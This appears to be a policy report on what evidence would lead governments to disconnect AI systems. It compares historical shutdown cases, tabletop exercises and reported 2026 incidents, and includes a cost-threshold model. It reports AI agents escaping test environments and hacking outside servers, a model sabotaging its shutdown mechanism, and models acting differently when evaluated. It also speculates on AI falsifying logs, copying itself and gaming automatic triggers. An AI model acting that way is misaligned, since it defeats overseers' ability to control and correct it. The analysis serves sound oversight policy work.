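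The grounding order initially affected 72 aircraft at three American airlines, based on the fleet sizes in GeekWire's *Canada grounds Boeing 737 MAX jets* (2019). But the FAA kept the MAX grounded for 20 months, until November 2020, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

### Quebec's asbestos

Quebec was one of the world's largest producers of chrysotile, or white asbestos, a fibrous mineral used in insulation and cement. In 1955 the British epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that men who had worked for at least 20 years in the dusty areas of an English asbestos factory had about ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1977 the World Health Organization's cancer agency concluded that asbestos, including chrysotile, causes cancer in people.

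The next year Quebec created a state company to invest in the industry, and it later took control of one of the largest producers. The mines supported whole towns, and the government wanted Quebecers to own more of their economy. The industry's supporters also had a partly valid scientific argument, because chrysotile is less likely than some other kinds of asbestos to cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. But chrysotile still causes mesothelioma and lung cancer.

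As other countries stopped using asbestos, Canada defended its exports. It challenged France's ban at the World Trade Organization and lost in 2001. As late as 2011, it blocked an international proposal that would have required exporters to get importing countries' informed consent before shipping chrysotile asbestos.

In June 2012 Quebec's government promised a loan of C$58 million to reopen the Jeffrey asbestos mine. The Parti Québécois promised during that summer's election campaign to cancel the loan, and it won in September. Within days the federal government stopped opposing the international rule on asbestos and offered up to C$50 million to help the mining region find other work. The province's last mines had already stopped production, so few jobs were at stake. No new medical discovery explains the change in policy. Canada banned asbestos, with some exceptions, at the end of 2018.

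### What made governments act faster

The table compares the four cases. All are dramatic and well documented, so they can't show how often governments act on evidence of harm. Warnings that officials quietly ignored and nobody later investigated would be much harder to find.

| | Groningen gas | Danish mink | Boeing 737 MAX | Quebec asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from warning to action | 25 years from the joint study to the decision to close; 5 from the regulator's advice | 6 weeks from the first papers on a complete cull; about a day from the minister hearing of the mutations | 135 days from the first crash; 3 from the second | 57 years from Doll's study to the end of public support |
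| Type of evidence | Earthquake records and damaged houses | Early laboratory results | Flight paths and wreckage | Decades of deaths among workers |
| Who produced it | Outside scientists, then the regulator | A public health institute | Crash investigators and satellite analysts | Medical researchers in several countries |
| Share of the economy | State gas revenue worth about 2% of GDP in 2013 and 0.4% in 2017 | Well under 1% of GDP | Few aircraft at first, but Boeing was a leading exporter | Tiny by 2012 |
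| Reversible? | Not under the 2024 law, though the gas is still there | Legally yes, but few farms restarted | Yes | Yes, until the 2018 ban |
| Compensation | €22 billion over 30 years for the region | About 29.5 billion kroner, including administration | Boeing paid airlines and victims' families | Up to C$50 million for the mining region |

Governments acted more readily when the victims were visible, especially when many died at once. The two MAX crashes killed 346 people in less than five months. Asbestos diseases, by contrast, usually take decades to appear, and many of the people exposed to Quebec's exports lived abroad. Groningen's residents had cracked walls and years of worry, which the inquiry compared to a disaster in slow motion. But Denmark acted before its government could point to deaths from the new variant, presumably because the pandemic had already shown how much harm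 a virus could do. A government that had seen one serious AI incident might likewise need much less evidence to act on the next.

Independent data mattered in Groningen, where two employees of the regulator overturned an estimate that the company and the country's scientific institutes had accepted for years. In Quebec, it was not enough to make the government act, even though the medical evidence was far stronger. Independent researchers can prevent a company from controlling what officials know, but they can't ensure that officials act on it.

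Other governments' decisions had opposite effects on the FAA and Canada. The FAA's refusal to ground the aircraft looked reckless because passengers could see that almost every other country had stopped flying it. Canada fought foreign asbestos bans because it saw them as a loss of customers. If one country disconnected an AI system, its neighbors might feel the same pressure as the FAA, but they would also have a chance to take over the lost business. A country gains no such business by continuing to fly a suspect aircraft.

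Elections don't reliably make governments act against valuable industries. An election ended Quebec's support for asbestos, but Dutch governments changed several times during the dispute over the Groningen gas field without closing it. Elections are also too slow when officials have only hours to decide.

A cheap, temporary step seems more useful, because the government needs less proof to justify it. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on a suspicion, and could return it to service once the company had fixed it. Disconnecting an AI facility for a few days would be just as easy to reverse. The Dutch also had a fairly cheap option, the nitrogen plant, but it would have taken years to build. Likewise, a government would need to arrange alternatives to an AI service, such as backups for hospitals, before it had to switch the service off.

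The Dutch and Quebec cases are also discouraging because both governments gave up their industries only after those industries had lost most of their value to them. AI facilities are becoming more valuable, so a host that waits in the same way may find the decision harder every year. Denmark's mink industry was small enough for the state to buy out. A country could probably compensate the owner of one AI site too, but the United States could hardly compensate its whole AI industry.

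None of these governments was dealing with something that could react to being stopped, but an AI system that expected a shutdown might falsify its logs or copy itself to other machines. The Dutch method of lowering the gas production limit a little each year would give such a system time to do this. Even the three days that the FAA took to ground the aircraft after the second crash could be too long.

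## How have officials responded to AI systems that escaped control?

Officials have dealt with escaped AI systems in simulated crises since 2025 and in real incidents in 2026. In the simulations, they treated cutting off a data center as one of the milder options. After the real incidents, governments investigated, sued and negotiated, but none appears to have ordered a facility to stop. The US government did take two AI models offline for 18 days in June 2026, but it was worried about how people might use them, not that the models might act on their own.

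### A simulated attack on Los Angeles

In 2025 RAND ran a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, each with different players. Predd and colleagues report that in each two-hour run, the players acted as the US president's most senior security advisers and discussed and chose responses to a simulated crisis. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those took part in the same run. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND and other research organizations.

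The players first learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories. They didn't communicate, so nobody knew what they wanted.

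Before they knew who was responsible, players disagreed about what to do. If China had attacked, they thought the United States should treat it as an act of war and prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If an AI system had escaped, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. Doing both would be very hard, so the players looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame. They wanted to isolate data centers that might be compromised, protect critical infrastructure and military communications, and prepare ways to stop dangerous robots and vehicles.

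This suggests that officials would need some reason to suspect a facility before disconnecting it, but not proof of who was behind the attack. Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favor more aggressive steps, even disruptive ones.

The players wanted shutdowns but doubted that the government could switch off the vehicles, robots and infrastructure at risk, because it didn't know which ones were vulnerable and had no way to coordinate with all the companies that made and ran them, some of which were abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, but others worried about security and civil rights. These doubts were about software-controlled machines, not specifically about data centers, which are far easier to find than a fleet of imported robots.

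In every run, players wanted to attack the AI agents once they knew the agents were responsible. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can destroy electronics over a wide area. Isolating a data center was the mildest of these options, though it is one of the harshest things a county could do to the owner. It might also have come too late, since Predd and colleagues report that many players thought the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

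Players expected emergency measures to do serious economic and social damage, and asked for estimates of how much, which they didn't have. They also wanted plans for shutting down vulnerable infrastructure without catastrophic effects on the public. But the published account doesn't record anyone refusing to act without the estimates.

### A developer the state had paid for

Players in Robot Insurgency faced little pressure to protect a particular company. European officials faced that pressure in the exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND Europe ran the exercises with the UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute. In each of the sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of their country's cabinet.

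In one scenario, criminals were using an advanced AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. Acting against the company therefore meant admitting that the government had failed to supervise it and accepting the political and economic damage of harming a strategic asset.

Embarrassment could delay a shutdown even if the shutdown cost almost nothing. A minister who had announced a company's funding would have to explain why it needed to be stopped, and might accept the company's assurances for another week instead. The leaders of the UAE and Saudi Arabia would face the same problem with G42 and Humain.

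Without clear triggers for declaring a crisis, participants also spent time debating whether they were in one. European officials couldn't check the model's risks for themselves and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them, which might be biased. Shamir and colleagues suggest that public funding and government contracts could give officials leverage to get more information. A state that backs a company may therefore be more reluctant to act against it but better able to find out what it is doing, if officials set the terms before they hand over the money.

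The second half of the exercise gave the government less reason to act. A rival released a model with the same abilities and few safety restrictions, and published its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. If the government had then shut down its national AI champion, the criminals could have switched to the rival's model, and the state would have borne the losses from a shutdown that gave it little protection.

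FlowGPT was doing what its users asked, so the exercise is better evidence about criminal misuse than about loss of control. A government would probably find it easier to act against a national champion that had lost control of its model, because the company could no longer promise to fix the problem by banning a few customers.

### What role play leaves out

Players in a two-hour exercise lose nothing by isolating a data center. They don't have to explain the decision to a hospital whose records have gone offline or deal with a chief executive who says the evidence is wrong. RAND also chose many of its players because they worked on AI or had shown an interest in it. A real cabinet would include people responsible for jobs or the budget who had barely thought about AI.

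Players in Robot Insurgency also received confirmation that AI agents had caused the attack, which officials may never get in a real one. The published findings describe what people discussed, but not how many would have ordered a shutdown, so they don't show that most American officials would disconnect a facility.

Real officials might act faster than players in these exercises, because fear is hard to simulate. Denmark's ministers took only about a day to order the mink cull. It is unclear whether role play makes people look more or less willing to act than they are. The exercises are better evidence of what governments lack, as when a former senior official asks how to switch off a group of machines and nobody can answer.

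### Two models offline in a day

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it can stop an AI system when it acted against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released both on June 9. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, and only selected partners could use Mythos 5. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government hadn't objected, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

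On Thursday evening, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and a second model.

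According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the models were still online when the government's order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The government went from Amazon's warning to a shutdown in roughly a day, compared with three days to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after the second crash.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but it led to a shutdown for everyone, which officials had been asking for all day. The government was responsible for the shutdown, even though the company carried it out. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular advanced AI model.

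### Why the government acted

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

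Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known software flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases of advanced models. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's findings, also thought the response was far out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders would ask.

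The government may have had another reason to act. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), citing Semafor, reports that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the weakness. But Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access with the company. China could also have tried to copy the model by studying its answers, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

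If that suspicion influenced the decision, competition with China was a reason to stop an American system. Leaving a powerful model online can also help China if Chinese users can reach it, although people who cite the race with China usually focus on how a shutdown would help China. Officials worried about a rival might therefore be quicker to stop a model that the rival could steal or misuse than one dangerous mainly to Americans.

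The government issued its order without waiting for harm to occur. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a case in which someone got around the safeguards and caused harm. Officials seem to have acted because they thought harm was possible, the company wouldn't cooperate, and they could reverse the order later.

### What the order cost and what it achieved

The order hurt American interests abroad more than its effect on Anthropic would suggest. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes how it clashed with a program Trump had created in July 2025 to sell complete American AI systems to allies, with faster export licenses for the companies taking part. Switching off one of the best American models without warning makes it harder to persuade allies to buy American AI.

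According to Nolan, former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controlled the infrastructure could unplug it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. No British official took part in the decision to withdraw it. Allies may respond by building their own systems, which would leave Washington with fewer models it can stop.

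The disruption to businesses was probably uneven. Anthropic's older models stayed online, so many customers could switch to them. But some companies had connected Fable 5 to their internal tools, and Mondaq warned them to look for software that called the model automatically. A business might not have known that it depended on Fable 5 until something stopped working.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Four days later it lifted the controls, and it got commitments from Anthropic in return. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to some new models, along with staff and computing power for testing.

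Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, though the filter also blocks harmless requests more often. The company says government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and thought they were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate and the researchers' praise applied to the old safeguards too, the original order looks less justified on technical grounds.

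A short shutdown may give a government leverage over a company as well as protection from a model. Anthropic had particular reasons to settle. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Few investors would want shares in a company whose best product the government might shut down again.

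The White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected to making the arrangement lasting, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported safety testing but disliked the government "picking the customers". An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government before release.

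The government had no licensing law for AI models, but after making one company take its models down, it could get another to hold back just by asking. Counting formal orders therefore understates how often officials restrain AI. Requests are also hard to challenge, because a company that complies with one has no order to take to court. Anthropic has said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear and fair process set out in law.

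### The incidents of summer 2026

An OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their AI systems hacked into places without authorization, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

These incidents were closer to loss of control than anything Anthropic's customers had done with Fable 5, but no government is known to have responded by ordering any of the companies to stop a model or close a data center. The White House chose a voluntary accord, which six technology companies signed in September. Officials can criticize a company that breaks the accord, but it gives them no power to shut anything down.

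Investigations have gone further, but slowly. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, is investigating several AI companies and reportedly began before the Hugging Face attack became public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, about four months after the attack. He claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law. He wants the court to make the company change its practices and give up profits from unlawful conduct, according to NetNewsLedger's *California sues OpenAI over safeguards after AI agent hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

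California says OpenAI admitted it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than the company had disclosed publicly. NetNewsLedger cautions that this doesn't mean 80 attacks on outside organizations. An agent might leave its test environment without breaking into anything. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI says that it has strengthened its safeguards and that California is singling it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

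California is taking legal action against OpenAI, an important local company based in San Francisco. This is some evidence that economic dependence doesn't completely protect AI developers. But the state isn't asking the court to close any data centers, and it could receive money if it wins.

The same day, the administration of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published proposals that would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. California doesn't have this power now, and legislators would have to approve it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom vetoed a kill-switch bill in 2024, so the incidents may have changed his mind. Or he may prefer an emergency power to a rule that every large developer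 must follow.

| Date in 2026 | What officials did | Effect on AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | The US Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Both models went offline for all users; some regained Mythos 5 after two weeks |
| June | The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | OpenAI delayed the full release |
| September 29 | The White House reached a voluntary accord with six companies | No required shutdown |
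| November 16 | California sued OpenAI | None so far |
| November 16 | California's administration proposed a power to stop models | None unless legislators approve it |

### Who would tell the White House?

To decide whether to stop a system, federal officials would need technical advice from someone other than its developer. The Commerce Department's center for testing advanced AI gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the center had no permanent leader in November. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

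The center has also stopped publishing its findings on particular AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. OpenAI has called for the center to get more money and support, which suggests that at least one major developer doesn't see the center as much of a threat.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that political advisers could soften findings to please the industry. Others think the center will get more money and attention if it is closer to the president. The change might help a warning reach Trump faster in an emergency, but could also make the warning easier to suppress.

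Trump has also set up a body called the Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks. Neither can replace engineers who can examine a system the night it escapes. Players in Robot Insurgency asked for such a team, and many pointed out that most people with the right skills worked for AI companies.

### Unwilling, or no need to act?

OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack and again in September, when it was having further trouble controlling its agents. Governments might have ordered a stop if OpenAI hadn't paused. The attack also seems to have been over before OpenAI disclosed it, so an emergency order could only have reduced the chance of another attack, which OpenAI was already trying to do.

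The White House's behavior in June supports this explanation. It spent about a day asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and used its legal powers only after the company refused. When OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, the White House didn't need to issue an order. If officials prefer to ask first, they will issue few orders as long as most companies cooperate, no matter how willing officials are to use force.

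Companies may also pause partly because they expect the government to order them to. After what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had a good reason to show that it could restrain itself. No official is known to have required OpenAI's pauses, but government power could still have influenced them.

The weakness of this explanation is that officials couldn't easily tell whether the pauses were enough. OpenAI decided what to stop and when to restart. KPBS reports that the company had already admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, and California says it then had trouble getting information from the company. Officials would have had good reason not to intervene if they had checked OpenAI's work and found it satisfactory, but the state of the federal testing center makes it more likely that they took a risk by accepting the company's word.

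It is also hard to explain why officials accepted much less evidence against Fable 5. They had only a demonstration that researchers could get around its safeguards, whereas in the Hugging Face case a company had actually been broken into. Part of the reason is probably that Fable 5 was available to the public, so someone could have exploited the weakness at any moment. The experimental agent inside OpenAI endangered outsiders only if it escaped again. Export controls also suited a product with foreign customers better than a company's internal tests.

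Politics may have mattered too. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the Commerce Department acted against it. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme concern about national security. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Two companies are too few to show whether politics played a part, especially when their systems posed such different dangers.

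The public accounts of these decisions don't describe officials holding back to protect taxes or jobs. But nobody had asked them to close a building, and OpenAI's pauses left its existing products online.

Officials would face a harder test than in any of these incidents if a company insisted its system was under control while the system was still attacking people. The closest case was Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable 5, when the White House argued for about a day before acting.

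## How strong would the evidence have to be?

The White House took two models offline on evidence that Anthropic considered thin, yet no government is known to have stopped anything after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials don't seem to require the same strength of evidence in every case, and they have good reason not to, because a short stop that protects the host country's own hospitals needs much less evidence than a long closure that would mostly help people abroad.

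### A simple rule

Suppose a system running in a host country may do serious harm, and the government is deciding whether to disconnect it. Four quantities matter:

- C is what acting would cost the host.
- L is the total harm the system would do, in all countries.
- e is the fraction of that harm that acting would prevent.
- s is the share of the harm that the host counts as its own.

A host government that does nothing has an expected loss equal to the probability of serious harm times s × L. Acting removes a fraction e of that loss and costs C. The government therefore gains by acting when the probability of serious harm is above the evidence threshold, C / (e × s × L).

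Suppose, for illustration, that a closure would cost $2 billion (about a month's revenue for a 1,000 MW campus full of recent chips) and that the system could do $500 billion of harm (about 1.5% of US GDP). If the closure would prevent half the harm and the host counted all of it, the threshold would be $2 billion divided by $250 billion, or 0.8%. The government should then act even if it was 99% sure that the system was harmless, because the remaining 1% chance of harm is above the threshold.

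If most of the victims live abroad and the host counts only 5% of the harm as its own, the threshold rises to 16%. It would rise to 80% if the operator could also restart the system in another country, so that the closure prevented only a tenth of the harm. The table also includes a stop that costs $100 million, roughly a week's revenue from the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi.

| Harm prevented (e) | Harm the host counts (s) | Threshold for a $2 billion closure | Threshold for a $100 million stop |
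|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 100% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 5% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 5% | 80% | 4% |

If the closure in the bottom row cost $2.5 billion instead of $2 billion, the threshold would reach 100%, and no evidence of danger could make the closure worthwhile for the host. A government might therefore refuse to act even if it believed every warning it had received.

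In September 2026 the British government rejected calls for a last-resort power to shut down AI systems. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", it said, adding that blocking models at home would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that this came days after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. A higher estimate would not have answered the government's objection, which was that blocking models in Britain would do little to reduce the risk.

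That objection is weaker for a system running in a British data center and attacking British hospitals. Lord Clement-Jones, who proposed the power, also wanted ministers to be able to shut down data centers during a national security threat, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. For such a system, e might be large, at least for a few days, and Britain would count nearly all the harm.

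### What the rule leaves out

Officials get blamed for false alarms, and at a threshold of 0.8%, only one system in 125 would go on to do serious harm. Closing all 125 would cost a government $250 billion and prevent $250 billion of harm, so it would break even, but 124 of the closures would have been unnecessary. The remaining one might look unnecessary too, since nobody would see the disaster it prevented.

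If an official dislikes being blamed for a false alarm as much as a $10 billion loss to the country, the official's threshold for acting would rise from 0.8% to about 4.6%. Fear of blame can also push officials toward acting, as it did in Denmark, where a minister's adviser warned that sparing some of the mink would look irresponsible. In most AI cases, fear of blame probably favors waiting, because the owner of an idle data center will complain immediately and loudly.

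People also disagree enormously about what value L should have. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, found no agreed definition of loss of control. They plotted 12 scenarios from the literature, ranging from cybersecurity incidents to human extinction, by severity and by how hard each would be to interrupt.

If a system could do only $1 billion of harm, a closure that cost $2 billion would never be worthwhile. If it could do $100 trillion of harm, roughly a year of the world's economic output, closure would be worthwhile once the chance of that harm exceeded one in 25,000, assuming the host counted all of the harm and could prevent half of it. Nobody can measure whether an AI system's chance of causing a catastrophe is one in 25,000 or one in a million. Two ministers who agreed on everything known about a system could still disagree about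 closing it if only one of them took extinction seriously.

Delay can also raise the threshold for a shutdown. Suppose a system is copying itself to other machines, so that the share of harm a shutdown would prevent halves every day. A threshold that starts at 0.8% would be 6.4% after three days and above 100% after seven. Officials who waited a week for better evidence might get it too late for a shutdown to be justified. But if the system can't spread, another day of investigation does little harm and might save the country $2 billion.

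Finally, the rule compares disconnection with doing nothing. If the developer could prevent most of the harm by correcting the model or revoking its passwords, e should include only the extra harm that a shutdown would prevent.

### Which evidence would move officials?

The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how far they would probably move a government, from least to most. The order is a judgment based on how governments have behaved in other cases.

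| Evidence | What it adds | Why officials might still wait |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | The model can behave dangerously | The conditions were artificial |
| A developer's warning | People who know the system are worried | Officials can't check the claim |
| An independent agency's finding | Somebody with no stake in the company agrees | Nobody has suffered any harm yet |
| A verified intrusion | The system has acted against outsiders | The company says it has fixed the fault |
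| Physical damage | The harm has spread beyond computers | An ordinary fault or a human attacker may be to blame |
| Deaths | The public can see what is at stake | Stopping the system may now be very hard |

Striking laboratory results may not tell officials what a system will do in ordinary use. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that in tests by the research group Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage, though some models still did it. Tests can also give false reassurance. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models often recognized when researchers were evaluating them, which made them less likely to act covertly.

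A developer's warning is more believable than its reassurance, because a company rarely gains by calling its own product dangerous. But Hubinger was talking about AI in general. A warning that identified one system and where it was running would be far more useful to a government able to shut that system down.

The table's order may not hold when the costs of acting differ. Amazon's demonstration against Fable 5 belongs near the top of the table, but the White House acted on it within about a day because taking a model offline was cheap and easy to reverse. In Groningen, gas production was higher in the year after an independent regulator warned that people could die, because cutting production would have cost the Dutch state billions.

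Tkeshelashvili and colleagues work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks, and list seven behaviors to watch for:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals
- manipulating people
- deceiving them
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong elsewhere
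- drifting away from safe behavior over time

They then rank the evidence on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 1, researchers have seen these behaviors only in experiments. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 includes repeated incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 includes measurable harm, or three or more of the behaviors in a single case. At Level 5, attempts to regain control no longer work and the harm is widespread.

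The scale is a sensible way to organize scattered reports, but the most persuasive evidence comes near the top. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4, dangerous systems may already be in wide use and there may be too little time left to contain them. A government that waits for deaths as proof may therefore have little chance of containing the systems by the time it acts.

The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit neatly into one level. It began inside a test, which suggests Level 1, but it hit a real company, which suggests at least Level 2. The levels also describe the risk in general, so a minister would still need to know whether a particular facility was dangerous.

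### Which system, and whose account of it?

Before disconnecting anything, officials have to establish that an AI system caused the harm, which system it was and where it is running. Suppose they are sure about the attack but can't tell which of ten similar buildings the system is in. Closing all ten would cost ten times as much, while closing one at random would prevent, on average, a tenth as much harm. Either way, the threshold would rise from 0.8% to 8%.

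*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on identifying the cause. They designed a series of checks for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and tried it on ten real and constructed incidents. The first check discards any incident that AI did not help cause. Five incidents got far enough through the checks to need an international response, two led to a milder alert, and three led to neither. The case listed under loss of control, in which an autonomous agent pursued its own strategy, led only to an alert.

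Often, no one person can see the whole chain of events. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer may discover that somebody has stolen its model without ever learning what the thief did with it. A hospital under attack knows about the damage but not which model is responsible. Somebody has to put the two reports together quickly.

At present, governments usually have to rely on the developer for evidence that an AI system is out of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that detection depends on companies' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators. It also found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. A company and a government could therefore agree on what had happened and still have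 no shared basis for deciding whether it was an emergency.

Alarms from several independent tests could make officials much more confident that a threat is real. Suppose they initially see a one-in-1,000 chance that a system has escaped control and will do serious harm. A test raises an alarm for 90% of such systems, but also for 5% of harmless ones. One alarm increases the probability to about 1.8%. A second alarm, from an equally accurate independent test, increases it to 24%, and a third to 85%.

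One alarm would justify the $2 billion closure for a host that counted all the harm and could prevent half of it. A host that counted only 5% of the harm would need two alarms, or three if the work could also move abroad. The alarms have to come from independent tests, however. If three agencies all read the same logs from the developer, and the AI system has falsified those logs, officials have only one source of evidence.

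### Agreed triggers

A government could decide in advance which events require a response. Gomez and colleagues take their model from public health. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report any case of smallpox, even if only one person has it. For AI, they propose that three events should lead to immediate escalation before anyone has confirmed harm:

- a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
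- somebody steals a model's weights
- the developer loses control

Existing laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues report that all four kinds of "serious incident" in the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, require harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. Under SB 53, the safety law California adopted in 2025, even the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. But SB 53 does cover a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, even if no one has been harmed.

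These are triggers for reporting, and an event worth reporting may not justify cutting the power. A sensible set of triggers would require stronger evidence for more disruptive steps. After one alarm, the operator might have to report it and preserve its records. Two alarms might justify a shutdown of a few days, with a long closure only if investigators confirmed the danger.

The main benefit of agreed triggers is to reduce blame, because an official who follows a published rule can defend a false alarm more easily than one who acted on instinct. Triggers would also save the time that RAND's players in Europe spent arguing about whether they were in a crisis. They wouldn't make a shutdown cheaper or more effective.

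Some triggers could work automatically. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, compares them to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a falling stock market. He recommends them for accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow. He wants deliberate, authorized steps against a system that is resisting control, because it will adapt to the response. Such a system might also learn an automatic trigger's threshold and stay just below it.

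False alarms are the main objection. Gary Barlet of Illumio warns that a switch could cause economic harm if someone used it "too aggressively or without clear standards", ITPro reports. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions will encourage people to raise alarms over minor incidents, which could make officials dismiss loss of control altogether. Both concerns are reasons to define the triggers carefully.

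Politicians have shown more interest in who should have the power to shut AI down than in what evidence should make them use it. An Australian private member's bill, introduced in September 2026, would require advanced AI systems to have a shutdown mechanism and let the government intervene "in serious circumstances", in the words of Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* (2026). The House of Representatives had not scheduled further debate on the bill. On September 16, the US Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act.

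*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes China's framework for handling emergencies, which dates from the early 2000s, as a foundation for governing AI risks. A Chinese framework for AI safety also calls for agreed guidelines on catastrophic risks. An existing chain of command would help officials respond, but they would still have to decide how much evidence should trigger a response.

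### Making it cheaper or more effective to act

Independent testing looks like the best value of the proposals. Avoiding one mistaken $2 billion closure would cover the US testing center's $10 million yearly budget for 200 years. But more money wouldn't stop models from behaving differently when tested. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also expect that one-off tests won't be enough for the next generation of systems, and recommend monitoring systems continuously after release.

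A short, reversible stop lowers the threshold by reducing C. In the hardest case in the table, the threshold falls from 80% for a $2 billion closure to 4% for a $100 million stop. But that assumes both prevent the same share of the harm, and a short stop may prevent much less. Gruetzemacher warns that if officials lift the restrictions before they have removed the threat, they will be back where they started. A hostile system might leave dormant copies on other machines. A three-day stop is therefore most useful when investigators use it to find out what the system has done, and can extend it if they need longer.

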